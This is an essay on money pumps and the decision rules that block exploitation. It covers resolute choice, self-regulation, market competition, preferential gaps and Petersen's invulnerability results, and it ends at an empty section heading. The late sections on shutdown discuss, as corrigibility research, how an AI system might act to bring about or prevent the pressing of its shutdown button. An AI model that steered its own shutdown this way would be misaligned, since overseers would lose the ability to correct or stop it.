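Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can pump a resolute agent with a benign cycle, but he doesn't think rationality requires anyone to be resolute. People differ in their ability to control themselves over time. This ability is usually stronger over an hour than over a year, and people can improve it with practice. How much self-control the scholar has affects which decision is sensible for her now, but her decision can be rational even if she has very little.

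He proposes a compromise that he calls wise choice. The agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and then picks one with an acceptable result. In the Upfront pump, the outcome depends on what the scholar can trust herself to do:

- If she can refuse C for the sake of A, but not B for the sake of C, she can reach A, A− or B. A beats both of the others, so she keeps it.
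- If she can't refuse either of them, she can reach only A− or B, so she pays the dean.
- If she can refuse B for the sake of C, but not C for the sake of A, she can reach A−, B or C. These form a circle of their own, and the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits all three, including paying the dean.

Some self-control may therefore be no protection if she has it at the wrong offer.

Rabinowicz compares a person over time to a married couple to show that a series of rational choices can add up to a loss. The wife ranks three options, from best to worst, as Y, X, Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. The couple starts with X. An exploiter lets the wife swap X for Y, then the husband swap Y for Z, and then the wife swap Z for X. If they pay a little for each swap, they end up with X again and less money, although neither has cyclic preferences and both know what is going on.

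The scholar's case differs from this one because she has the same preferences at every offer. Gustafsson responds to a similar comparison between an agent's successive selves and players in a game. He argues that selves who agree about everything and know what the earlier ones have done should have no trouble coordinating. If they still end up paying, he attributes this to their preferences.

McClennen would instead have the agent's present and future selves coordinate. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his idea of a "cooperative arrangement" between them. In the Upfront pump, they would agree to refuse every offer. The scholar prefers A to A− at every point, so each of her selves does better under this arrangement than if she looks ahead and pays. Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* that, on McClennen's view, this gives the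 later self a reason to honour the earlier one's resolve.

The difficulty comes at the third offer. As Gustafsson points out, the agent prefers C to A then, just as she did when she made the plan. The self who made the plan would therefore be pleased if she broke it at that stage. The plan works only if her earlier selves can count on her to refuse the offer, even though none of them will want her to when the time comes.

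In *Exploitable Preference Changes*, McClennen (2009) argued that money pumps presuppose backward induction, that backward induction is unconvincing for such offers, and that an agent can therefore drop some of the axioms without practical harm. The Upfront pump, which appeared eleven years later, avoids one familiar complaint about backward induction because it assumes nothing about how an agent behaves after a mistake. But it still assumes that a rational agent takes what it prefers at each offer, which defenders of resolute choice deny.

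The dean loses his $20 if the scholar is disposed to refuse C, whether or not refusing is rational. So the dispute over rationality matters to Omohundro's forecast mainly because it bears on whether an agent would keep that disposition once it saw that breaking the plan would get it something better.

### Self-regulation

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends a rule called self-regulation, which doesn't require the agent to stick to a plan. As Gustafsson describes it, the agent considers which outcomes it would choose if it could pick directly from everything still available. It then avoids, if it can, any step that may lead by permitted choices to an outcome it would not have chosen.

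The scholar refuses A− at the first offer in the Upfront pump because she would never pick it from the full menu. At the second offer, A− is gone, and the contracts B and C are both acceptable. She can take B and stop, or refuse it and take C at the third offer. Either way, she has paid nothing and hasn't had to remember a plan. But if she expected to end with B, she acted against a preference by refusing A−, because she prefers A− to B.

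Gustafsson's main objection is that the argument for backward induction in the Upfront pump applies to her as well. If refusing A− leads to B, and she prefers A− to B, then refusing A− is irrational. Ahmed has two replies:

- Self-regulation prevents exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to what rationality requires. It is relevant to whether an agent has to repair itself in order to stop losing money.
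- Given what she will choose later, the scholar should take the step that leads to something she would have picked from the full menu. Gustafsson answers that this more or less restates self-regulation instead of supporting it.

One might instead look for a tree in which the rule fails by its own standard, and John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump seems to be one. It assumes the scholar would accept a small loss on any contract to move one step up her circle, so she prefers A− to B, B− to C, and C− to A.

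```
First choice
├── A− or B  (she takes A−)
├── B− or C  (she takes B−)
└── C− or A  (she takes C−)
```

Whichever branch the agent takes, she ends up with a worse version of something another branch offered. If she takes the top branch, for example, she gets A−, when the bottom branch offered A. Self-regulation can't help, because every branch leads to an outcome she would not have picked from all the available outcomes.

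However, an exploiter can't rely on this tree to make a profit. Suppose the agent starts with A. If she takes the top branch, he gains $20 and gives up nothing, but he can't make her take it. In the other branches he has to trade B or C for A, and he may value what he gives up more than what he gets. The agent may also gain, since she prefers C−, an assistant professorship minus $20, to the contract she started with. Ahmed made this point about the exploiter, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz agree that the tree is unsuitable as an exploitation scheme.

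Gustafsson repairs it by letting chance decide which contract she gets. The scholar now starts with a ticket that gives her A, B or C, each with probability one-third. The dean offers to let her keep the ticket and be left alone for $20. If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers her a swap, with $40 missing from the new contract:

| She draws | He offers | She prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A | C with $40 missing | The offer |
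| B | A with $40 missing | The offer |
| C | B with $40 missing | The offer |

She would accept in every case, so refusing to pay $20 at the start leaves her with an equal chance of each contract and $40 less. Paying leaves her with the same chances and only $20 less. The original ticket is better than both, but she knows she will swap after the draw, so she can't get its prospects. Self-regulation rules out a step only if she can avoid it, and every step here leads to something she wouldn't have picked, so she pays the $20.

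A resolute scholar could avoid exploitation by planning to keep whatever she draws. She would then have to turn down a contract she prefers, no matter what she drew, whereas in the Upfront pump she needed resolve only once.

### What a plan costs

Resolute choice protects the scholar only against offers she has planned for. *Physics of risk and uncertainty in quantum decision making* (2008) traces inconsistency over time to the fact that nobody planning for the distant future can know all the circumstances that will arise. Suppose the dean presents each swap as the only one he will ever offer. The scholar considers A and C, plans to take C, and pays $20. When he unexpectedly offers B, she makes a new plan and pays another $20. She does the same when he offers A, and has then lost $60 despite carrying out every plan she made.

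She could plan to refuse any offer she hasn't foreseen, but then she would have to turn down a full professorship at $6,000 with no bribe if the dean offered her one. The comparison rule, which forbids her to take anything she likes less than what she has already turned down, would let her accept it.

She also needs a way to keep to the plan. If willpower isn't enough, she can change what her later self would gain. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models commitment devices in which an agent pays in advance to place rewards along its chosen path, or removes options, as a deadline does. For example, the scholar could leave $600 with a friend who will return it only if she turns down C. Taking C would then bring in only $400 more than A in the first year, and she chooses by rank when the difference is that small. The deposit costs her nothing as long as she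 keeps to the plan and the friend is honest.

*Who Are I* (2021) concludes that an agent who foresees the inconsistency but has no such device should choose an equilibrium, which is a plan that none of its selves would want to deviate from. For the scholar in the Upfront pump, that means paying the dean.

Finding the best plan can also take a lot of computation. A resolute agent can't simply work back from the end of the tree, as backward induction does, because what it should do at one point may depend on parts of the tree it can no longer reach. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* therefore predicts that backward induction will be at best an auxiliary tool. Suppose an agent faces ten yes-or-no choices with a coin toss after each. Backward induction evaluates 349,525 choice points, one at a time. A complete plan has to cover only the 1,023 choices that could arise if the agent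 follows it, but there are 2^1,023 such plans, a number with 308 digits. An agent would need some shortcut to compare them.

It can also be hard to tell a temptation from a good reason to replan. Rabinowicz's discussion of betting includes a case that shows the problem. Suppose a woman thinks a horse has a 75% chance of winning a race that evening. She plans to drink in the meantime, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this will lower her estimate to 50% for no good reason. A bookmaker offers her a series of bets:

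1. For $1, she gets $5 if her estimate drops.
2. For $15, she gets a ticket that pays $20 if the horse wins. If her estimate doesn't drop, he refunds the price.
3. If her estimate does drop, he will buy the ticket back for $10.

Each bet is fair by the estimate she has when she makes it. If her estimate doesn't drop, she loses $1 on the first bet. If it does, she makes $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the ticket, so she is $1 down either way.

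A resolute bettor buys both bets and plans never to sell the ticket. This is sensible if she changes her mind because she is drunk. But if she has seen the horse limping, she should sell. Her plan could make an exception for new evidence, but then that evening, possibly drunk, she would have to judge whether the horse was really limping.

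## Choosing whom to trade with

The bettor could also have avoided the bookmaker. Under the rules so far, an agent decides which offers to accept regardless of who makes them. An agent can instead choose whom to trade with and ignore everyone else. How well this works depends on what the other party is exploiting.

A money pump exploits the structure of the agent's preferences. The dean could tell the scholar all his offers in advance, and she would still pay if she judged each one by itself. If she looks ahead, he can use the Upfront Money Pump, which works even though she knows everything he knows. A better-informed trader exploits ignorance instead, and can profit from anyone, including an expected-utility maximizer. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether the loss would stop if the other party disclosed everything he knew. Gustafsson also mentions Briggs's suggestion that what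 matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, rather than whether he knows more.

Bales points out that an agent who satisfies the axioms is still open to most of the ways people take advantage of each other in practice. Fraudsters supply false information, employers and armies rely on power or threats, and investors profit from understanding the market better than others do. If the dean credibly threatened to withdraw the scholar's contract unless she gave him $20, she might do best to pay even if her preferences fitted a utility function. An exploiter who couldn't money-pump her could switch to one of these methods.

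### Trading with someone who knows more

Suppose a seller knows what an item is worth to him, and the buyer knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The item is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, so a trade could always benefit both of them. The buyer makes one offer, p, which the seller accepts if the item is worth less than p to him.

If she offers p dollars, up to $100, the items she gets are worth p/2 to the seller on average, and so 0.75p to her. An offer of $60 buys items worth an average of $45 to her, for an average loss of $15 per purchase. Offering more than $100 doesn't help, because the average item is worth only $75 to her. If she values every dollar equally, her best choice is to offer nothing, so an expected-utility maximizer would refuse to trade too.

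If neither the buyer nor the seller knew the item's value, any price between $50 and $75 would benefit both on average. She could also trade safely with the informed seller if the item were worth more than twice as much to her as to him. But if she doesn't realize that he knows the value, she may offer $60 and lose money. The loss would come from her mistaken belief rather than her preferences, and the axioms don't guarantee that her beliefs are true.

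This is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the people whose goods are worth least. The economist George Akerlof described it in his 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose buyers first offer $75, which is what the items are worth to them on average. Owners who value their items at more than $75 withdraw, and the remaining items are worth an average of only $56.25 to buyers. If buyers lower their offer to $56.25, more owners withdraw, and the average falls to about $42. This continues until nobody trades. A warranty or an independent inspection can make trade possible again, so insisting on one helps protect buyers from informed sellers.

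Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result in 1982, known as the no-trade theorem. It makes four assumptions:

- The traders maximize expected utility and don't seek risk for its own sake.
- They have already made every trade that could benefit some of them without harming others.
- They started with the same probabilities, and differ only in the information they have received since.
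- It is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make the proposed trade. Each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Under these assumptions, new private information can't lead to a trade that any trader expects to benefit from. If the traders strictly dislike risk, they don't trade at all. Each trader reasons that the others would accept only if their own information favoured the trade, so it no longer looks advantageous.

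The buyer and seller above don't satisfy the second assumption, since the item is worth more to her than to him. Real traders may also want insurance, or believe that they are right and everyone else is wrong. The theorem is still a good reason to ask, about any offer, why the other party wants the trade. It doesn't protect the scholar, because she violates the first assumption. She wants to swap contracts with the dean even when neither has learned anything new.

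### Recognizing an exploiter

Several signs might lead the scholar to suspect a money pump:

- The trader offers her something she has already given up.
- He charges a fee for every swap.
- He knows her preferences unusually well.
- He repeats offers she has refused, as in Rabinowicz's pump against foresight.
- He seems not to care which contract he holds. After each lap he has the same contracts as before and $60 more.

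Honest traders show some of these signs too. A currency exchange sells a traveller euros before her holiday and buys back the leftovers afterwards, making money both times. She ends up back in her original currency with less of it, but she needed the euros while she was away. A screen that checked only for fees and for returns to earlier options would flag this business.

In the Upfront pump, the dean never makes a second offer. The scholar could refuse to deal with him at all, but she would want to reverse that decision once he had contract C to offer, so she would again need resolve or an outside device.

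An exploiter can also divide his offers among several people. One official swaps C for the scholar's A, a second swaps B for her C, and a third swaps A for her B. Each charges $20 and deals with her only once, so none sells back anything he took from her. The officials can then exchange contracts among themselves and start again. *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes a similar hypothetical partnership in a market for a single risky asset. Ms. Ping and Mr. Pong pump Mr. X, who estimates the asset's future return from its return over the past year. His willingness to buy depends on past prices, which other people's trades can change.

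Splitting the offers among several traders defeats a screen that keeps separate records on each trader. The comparison rule still works because it has the scholar remember what she has turned down, no matter who offered it.

The signs can also mislead. Sethi's *Guessing Games* discusses trading so anonymous that even the exchange doesn't know who the traders are. This helps insiders hide, but it also lets outsiders look for patterns that suggest inside information and copy the trades. Someone can then make money by faking such a pattern and waiting for others to copy it. An exploiter who knew what the scholar was looking for could similarly begin with a few generous offers, or take his $20 out of the salary instead of charging a visible fee.

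### How many honest traders a screen turns away

Suppose 2% of traders are exploiters, and a screen flags 90% of them along with 5% of honest traders. These figures are invented, but they show a problem with any screen for something rare. Out of 1,000 traders, the results would be:

| | Exploiters | Honest traders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Accepted | 2 | 931 | 933 |

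About 73% of the refused traders are honest. If only one trader in 500 were an exploiter, the figure would be about 97%.

The screen may still be worth using, because it reduces the share of exploiters among the traders the agent accepts from 2% to about 0.2%. If each exploiter would have taken $60, refusing 18 of them saves her $1,080. She also loses 49 honest offers, so the screen leaves her better off as long as an honest offer is worth less than about $22 on average. Refusing everyone would be better than using the screen only if honest offers were worth less than about 13 cents on average.

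She could reduce the false alarms by giving flagged traders a second, equally accurate check and refusing only those who fail both. If errors in the two checks are independent, she would refuse about 16 exploiters and only two or three honest traders. But the errors may not be independent, because an honest broker who charges a fee on every swap could fail both checks for the same reason.

The share of exploiters is hard to estimate, partly because people disagree about what counts as exploitation. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a 2013 forum discussion, one participant suggested casinos, since a habitual gambler wants money but still takes bets that lose on average. Another objected that the gambler may be paying for the pleasure of gambling.

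### Competition between exploiters

An agent that can't recognize exploiters may still benefit if they compete. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a consumer who has 3 units of a good to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Writing c₁, c₂ and c₃ for what she consumes on each day, on day 1 she wants to maximize

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).

On day 1 she therefore wants to consume equal amounts on days 2 and 3. On day 2, however, she again gives the future half the weight of the present and maximizes ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. She now wants to consume twice as much on day 2 as on day 3, a change she does not foresee on day 1.

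A monopolist can offer the agent just enough to get her to accept one trade on day 1 and another on day 2. Competing traders let her exchange a unit on one day for a unit on any other day.

| | With a monopolist | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

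The monopolist leaves her with less on each day and keeps about a third of a unit. This is a Dutch book in the economists' sense, a series of trades that strictly reduces what someone started with. In Laibson's model, the monopolist can be a different person each day, so neither trader has to plan the whole money pump, and checking each one separately would reveal no cycle. With competing traders, she changes her mind just as much but loses nothing. She would also be safe from the monopolist if she correctly predicted her own day-2 choice.

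Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that this protection holds much more generally, whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour. This is because a trade at market prices exchanges goods of equal market value, so a consumer who spends everything she has ends with goods worth as much as those she started with. She cannot end with a strictly smaller bundle, because it would be worth less.

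The theorem requires competitive prices that consumers know in advance and that stay fixed. It also requires preferences to be time-separable, meaning that the value of consuming something on one day doesn't depend on consumption on other days. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, retell Laibson and Yariv's example of what can happen otherwise. On day 1, the consumer cares only about c₃. On day 2, she maximizes

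ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂,

where α is between 0 and 1. At suitable prices, she saves everything for day 3 if she has little left on day 2, but beyond a certain point more wealth makes her spend more that day and save less. If she foresees this on day 1, she does better by her day-1 preferences if she throws some of her wealth away. Separability isn't strictly necessary, though, and Selden and Wei found other kinds of changing preferences that are safe in a competitive market.

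Transaction costs weaken the protection. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, concluded that in a market with such costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people mispredict their own behaviour.

The theorem doesn't cover the scholar, whose preferences run in a circle at a single moment instead of changing from day to day. Competition would still reduce what she pays. If several officials offered the same swaps, and each swap cost them $1 in paperwork, they would undercut one another until the fee was close to $1. A lap would then cost her about $3 instead of $60, but competition wouldn't make her stop.

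### What competition doesn't prevent

Avoiding a Dutch book doesn't guarantee a good result. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and predicts her own choices correctly. She knows that on day 2 she will sell some of her day-3 consumption, so she consumes more on day 1. She ends with 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off if nobody had been able to trade.

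Competition also works poorly when customers overlook part of the price. Laibson's example is a $29.99 printer whose ink would cost $2,400 over four years at 500 pages a month. He models a bank in the same way. In an example with invented figures, an account costs the bank $100 to run, half the customers pay $90 in fees they didn't anticipate, and the other half avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. Competition drives the price of opening an account down to $55, where the bank makes no profit. Customers who overlook the fees pay $145 in all, while careful customers spend the equivalent of $65.

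A rival offering an account for $100 with no hidden fees would have no reason to explain to customers how the first bank makes its money. Customers who understood the explanation would stay with the first bank and avoid its fees, which would cost them $65 instead of $100.

Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, agree that firms will compete hard for customers they expect to exploit, and may return much of the profit through low opening prices. They describe two limits to this protection:

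- If a bank paid people to open accounts, some would take the payment and avoid the fees. When there are enough such people, firms can't lower the opening price far enough to return all the hidden fees to their other customers.
- A lender can offer a quick repayment plan that a borrower expects to follow, alongside a slower one that she will actually choose. She underestimates the cost of the loan and borrows too much, even if competition leaves the lender no profit.

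Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, show that traders can even use a market to exploit people, through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. The people they consider decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one earlier buyer and copying the purchase if that person did well. If a lottery gains its buyer $1 nine times in ten and loses $20 otherwise, nine out of ten such people will buy it, even though it loses $1.10 on average. Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not protect these people, because they misjudge the asset itself. The consumers in the theorem may be wrong about themselves, but they know the prices and what they are buying.

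### Losses without an exploiter

Screening trading partners doesn't help when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Suppose the scholar's university has one post of each kind, and every year one of the two posts she doesn't hold becomes vacant at random. The university charges $20 for a transfer, just enough to cover the paperwork. Whichever post she holds, she prefers exactly one of the other two, so she has an even chance of moving each year. Over 30 years she can expect to move 15 times, going round the circle five times and paying $300, the same amount the dean could have taken deliberately in an afternoon.

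Every vacancy the scholar sees is genuine, and everyone she deals with is honest. Bales notes that losses of this kind give an agent reason to guard only against the cycles that events are likely to produce, whereas an adversary could look for any weakness in its preferences. The comparison rule would be enough for the scholar. If she kept her post whenever the rule permitted no option, she would move at most once in the 30 years and pay at most $20.

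## Whether an agent with these rules ends up acting like a utility maximizer

A rule that blocks exploitation is supposed to leave the agent's preferences unchanged. But if an agent following the rule makes exactly the choices that some expected-utility maximizer would make, its original preferences no longer seem to matter, and following the rule looks equivalent to revising them. Whether this happens depends on what counts as matching a utility function.

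### A utility function for any behaviour

With enough freedom in describing outcomes, we can find a utility function that matches any agent's choices, whether or not the agent follows rules that block exploitation. The scholar who pays the dean $60 and gets her own contract back has no utility function over contracts and money, but she does have one over contracts at particular times. It assigns more utility to C than to A after the first offer, more to B than to C after the second, and more to A than to B after the third. Bales describes a trader who swaps fruit in a circle in the same way, and constructs a utility function for any agent by assigning positive utility to each action the agent actually takes and zero to all others.

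The recipe produces a utility function only after the scholar has chosen. If she had refused the third offer, the recipe would have given her a function that favoured refusing. So the dean can't predict whether she will accept a fourth offer just from knowing that she has a utility function in this sense. Bales concludes that expected utility theory makes predictions only if something limits the functions an agent may have. Those limits need separate support, for example from how developers train current AI systems or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals.

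A natural restriction is to hold the outcomes fixed, so that contract A counts as the same outcome however the scholar got it. The patches for cyclic preferences then don't make her a utility maximizer. Suppose she plans to end the standard pump with B, and keeps it when the dean offers A−. If he had offered her a choice between B and A− with no earlier trades, she would have taken A−. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires u(B) ≥ u(A−) and the second requires u(A−) > u(B). Thornley makes this point about resolute agents, and it also applies to the comparison rule. Under that rule she refuses to swap C for B after giving up A, but would make the same swap if it were her first offer.

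### Filling the gaps in advance

Preferential gaps are a harder case, because an agent that may choose either way can easily make the same choices as a utility maximizer. Trammelling occurs when repeated choices gradually lead an agent to act as though its gaps were filled. For example, an observer who saw an agent take B rather than A− in the Single-Souring Money Pump might conclude that the agent prefers B, when it is only following the comparison rule. After enough choices of this kind, its behaviour might show no gaps.

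Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them deliberately. Suppose a graduate has a gap between a hospital job (A) and an orchestra job (B), and adding $1,000 to the hospital salary (A+) doesn't close it. A coin toss will decide which swap she can make:

```
Coin toss
├── heads: she has A
│   ├── keep A
│   └── swap A for B
└── tails: she has B
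    ├── keep B
    └── swap B for A+
```

Under the strict-preference rule, she keeps whatever she has, so she ends with A or B, each with probability one-half. If she commits before the toss to making both swaps, she ends with B or A+, each with probability one-half. The orchestra job is as likely as before, and the hospital job now pays $1,000 more. She therefore prefers the commitment, although she has no preference for either swap on its own.

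If the coin is biased, she may have to fill the gap partly at random. If heads has a probability of 60%, making both swaps would raise the chance of the orchestra job from 40% to 60%, and she can't say whether that is an improvement. She can keep the chance at 40% by swapping A for B only two times in three.

| | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps what she has | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Makes both swaps | 0% | 60% | 40% |
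| Swaps A for B two times in three, and B for A+ always | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The last row is the same as the first except that 40 percentage points have moved from A to A+, so she prefers it. She now acts as though A+ were better than B, and A and B were equally good. A utility function with u(A) = u(B) = 0 and u(A+) = 1 fits all her choices in this tree.

Wentworth usually describes such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change, and the commitment as a deal between them. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he said that a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences should commit to the same behaviour, but he had never worked through the mathematics.

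### Whether the rule is to blame

Thornley replies that the argument assumes one particular decision rule. The graduate misses an improvement only because she follows the strict-preference rule. If she applied the Caprice Rule to whole plans, she would never plan to keep both jobs when the coin is fair, because making both swaps is better. She could do this without changing her preferences. Sami Petersen, who wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, agrees that Wentworth and Lorell implicitly assume a way of choosing that passes up sure gains.

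One of Thornley's critics tried to restore the pressure toward utility maximization by adding an earlier choice: whether the agent keeps its rule or fills the gap in its preferences. The agent then faces the single-sweetening tree, where it can keep A, or trade A for B and then possibly trade B for A+. Suppose its current rule is to toss a coin at each choice.

| | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its rule | 50% | 25% | 25% |
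| Always gives up A, then tosses a coin | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives up A, then takes A+ three times in four | 0% | 25% | 75% |

The second row isn't clearly better than the first, because it makes B more likely. The third row leaves the chance of B at 25% and turns every chance of A into a chance of A+. The agent would prefer the third row to the first, so someone could charge the agent a small fee for filling the gap in its preferences.

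The critic withdrew the example after realizing that an agent following the Caprice Rule never keeps A in this tree. Such an agent ends with B or A+ under its existing rule. It has a preferential gap between them, so no way of dividing the chances is better than another, and it has no reason to pay. But the critic now suspected that such an agent doesn't need to modify itself because it already behaves like one with complete preferences.

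### Petersen's rule

Petersen's post, from 2023, gives a formal rule for agents with gaps and proves that it prevents them from choosing badly by their own preferences. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), who is not the Bradley of the holiday puzzle. Strong Maximality works by elimination:

1. Drop every option that the agent likes less than some other option.
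2. Drop any remaining option that the agent considers exactly as good as one already dropped, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, is indifferent between A− and B, and can't compare A with B. The first step removes A−. The second removes B because B is no better than A−, which the agent has already rejected.

Petersen applies this test to whole plans and adds a memory. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan at a given point if

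- (a) the plan passes the test among the plans still available, and
- (b) no other plan that passes now was more choiceworthy earlier, in the sense that it passed then and this one failed.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the plans that lead to A and B satisfy (a) at the start, while the plan that leads to A− fails because A is better. Once the agent has given up A, both remaining plans satisfy (a), but (b) excludes A−. In the single-sweetening tree, the plan that leads to A fails (a) at the start because A+ is available, so the agent has to give up A and may end with either B or A+. Condition (b) applies only to plans that satisfy (a), so the agent never has to act against a preference.

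Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain. The main step in his proof is that a plan is acceptable at the start exactly when what remains of it is acceptable at every later point the agent reaches by following it. The agent therefore can't end with a result it ruled out at the start, and it ruled out every result that was worse than some available alternative.

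He proves versions of this for different ways of planning:

- An agent that chooses naively, picking an acceptable plan afresh at each point, is invulnerable if it knows the tree. Chance events don't change this, provided that their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need that proviso. It does need condition (b), because Strong Maximality alone can lead it to a worse result.
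- For a resolute agent the result is immediate, because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

Wentworth had suggested that the counterexamples to his argument depend on small trees, which leave out most of the trades a real agent could make. Petersen's theorems hold for finite trees of any size, but they assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Bradley showed that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option exactly when there is no such cycle. The scholar's preferences contain one, and the rule eliminates all three contracts if the dean offers them together. Petersen has since listed a paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes a search for the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive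 preferences.

Older theorems seem to contradict these results. The economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent can avoid regrettable consequences in all decision trees only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Independence. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) cites Epstein and Le Breton's 1993 result that, under minimal assumptions, only expected-utility maximizers avoid reversing their preferences as they learn more.

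Much of the conflict comes from how the agent treats options it can no longer reach. Hammond's approach requires an agent partway through a decision tree to choose as it would if the remaining part were the whole tree. Condition (b) violates this requirement, just as the comparison rule violates Gustafsson's principle that lost options don't matter. Forgone options also matter in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, where an agent that tries to minimize regret and learns nothing new along the way avoids reversals if it keeps counting the opportunities it has given up.

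### Trees the agent does not fully know

An agent that never loses out could still be trammelled, which Petersen addresses separately. For decision trees the agent knows, he and Eric Chen distinguish what a rule permits, what it requires and what the agent happens to do. Their example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the water, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the hay. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

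He does prove results for agents that are unaware of parts of the tree, meaning they haven't considered some of the choices they will face. If the new branches lead only to outcomes the agent already knew it could reach, its choices are no more restricted than before. New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent picks B over A, believing this choice is final, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. An extended version of the rule takes the earlier choice into account and makes the agent keep B because it could have had A, so its behaviour no longer shows the gap between B and A−.

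Petersen limits how far this can go by sorting options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. He proves that the agent remains free to choose among the best options in each class whenever they are available, which gives it at least as many options as there are classes.

The guarantee is limited. Suppose the graduate could get a hospital job or an orchestra job at any of 100 salaries. Pairing a job from one class with a job from the other gives 10,000 possible pairs. The only pair in which the theorem guarantees that she stays free to choose is the best-paid hospital job and the best-paid orchestra job. Her earlier choices could determine which job she must take in many of the other pairs.

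Many ordinary gaps also don't fit into classes. The homeowner who can't compare her house with $400,000 would presumably sell it for $4 million. She can compare the house with $4 million, and $4 million with $400,000, but not the house with $400,000, so she can't consistently assign the three to classes. The theorem covers gaps that no price can close. Thornley wants AI systems to have roughly this kind of gap between being shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to interfere with a shutdown button.

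### Whether the trammelling happens at the start

Wentworth objected that Petersen's rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". In his view, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans when it is switched on, and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan.

The graduate's coin toss shows why this is a serious objection. With a fair coin, she has four plans:

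| With A, she | With B, she | Possible results | Petersen's rule | Utility function that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps A | Keeps B | A or B | Forbids it | None |
| Takes B | Takes A+ | B or A+ | Permits it | B between A and A+ |
| Takes B | Keeps B | B | Permits it | B above A+ |
| Keeps A | Takes A+ | A or A+ | Permits it | B below A |

The rule forbids only the plan that no utility function fits. To keep A rather than take B, the agent needs u(A) ≥ u(B), and to keep B rather than take A+, she needs u(B) ≥ u(A+). Together these imply u(A) ≥ u(A+), which contradicts her preference for A+ over A.

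Something similar holds more generally if the agent can randomize between plans and a finite set of utility functions represents the gaps in its preferences, as under the Caprice Rule. By a standard result about convex sets, if no available plan does better than the chosen one on all the functions at once, the chosen plan maximizes some weighted average of them, which is itself a utility function. Wentworth is therefore right about what an agent does within a single known tree.

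Petersen replies that he uses "trammelling" to mean that the set of permitted options shrinks, and picking one plan doesn't shrink it. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B might take A+ from the same menu next time. A utility function that fits one menu can also fail on another. Suppose an observer assumes the agent is indifferent between A+ and B, which fits its choices from the first menu. The observer would then expect the agent to choose B+ from a menu of A+, B and B+, but it might well choose A+.

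Thornley gives a sequence of choices that seems to distinguish such an agent from a utility maximizer. The agent swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. If it made the first two swaps because it was indifferent between A and B, it should have wanted B+. The critic answered that a utility maximizer who liked A best could make the same choices, since it can take a roundabout route to A. This is correct for a single sequence, and the two kinds of agent can be told apart only across several, for instance if copies of the agent in the same situation end up with different things.

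A utility function that comes from picking a plan is more informative than one built with Bales's recipe, because it predicts what the agent will do in the rest of the tree. But nobody can work it out from the agent's preferences before the agent picks a plan. Until the graduate picks hers, an observer who knows her preferences and her rule can predict only that she won't plan to keep both jobs.

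The timing matters for the shutdown button. If an AI system picked between a plan in which someone presses the button and one in which nobody does, it might then work to carry out its choice. Petersen agreed that his rule alone doesn't prevent this. Thornley's proposal adds further requirements, and Petersen had not yet worked out how a system that met all of them would behave.

Another participant in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* pointed to the single-sweetening tree. If nobody has pressed the button in outcomes A and A+, but somebody has in B, a system that foresees A+ must first give up A for B. Petersen replied that the system may still end with either B or A+. That is true, but his rule still requires the system to give up A for B, and so to cause the button to be pressed.

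## What exploited people, institutions and AI systems have done

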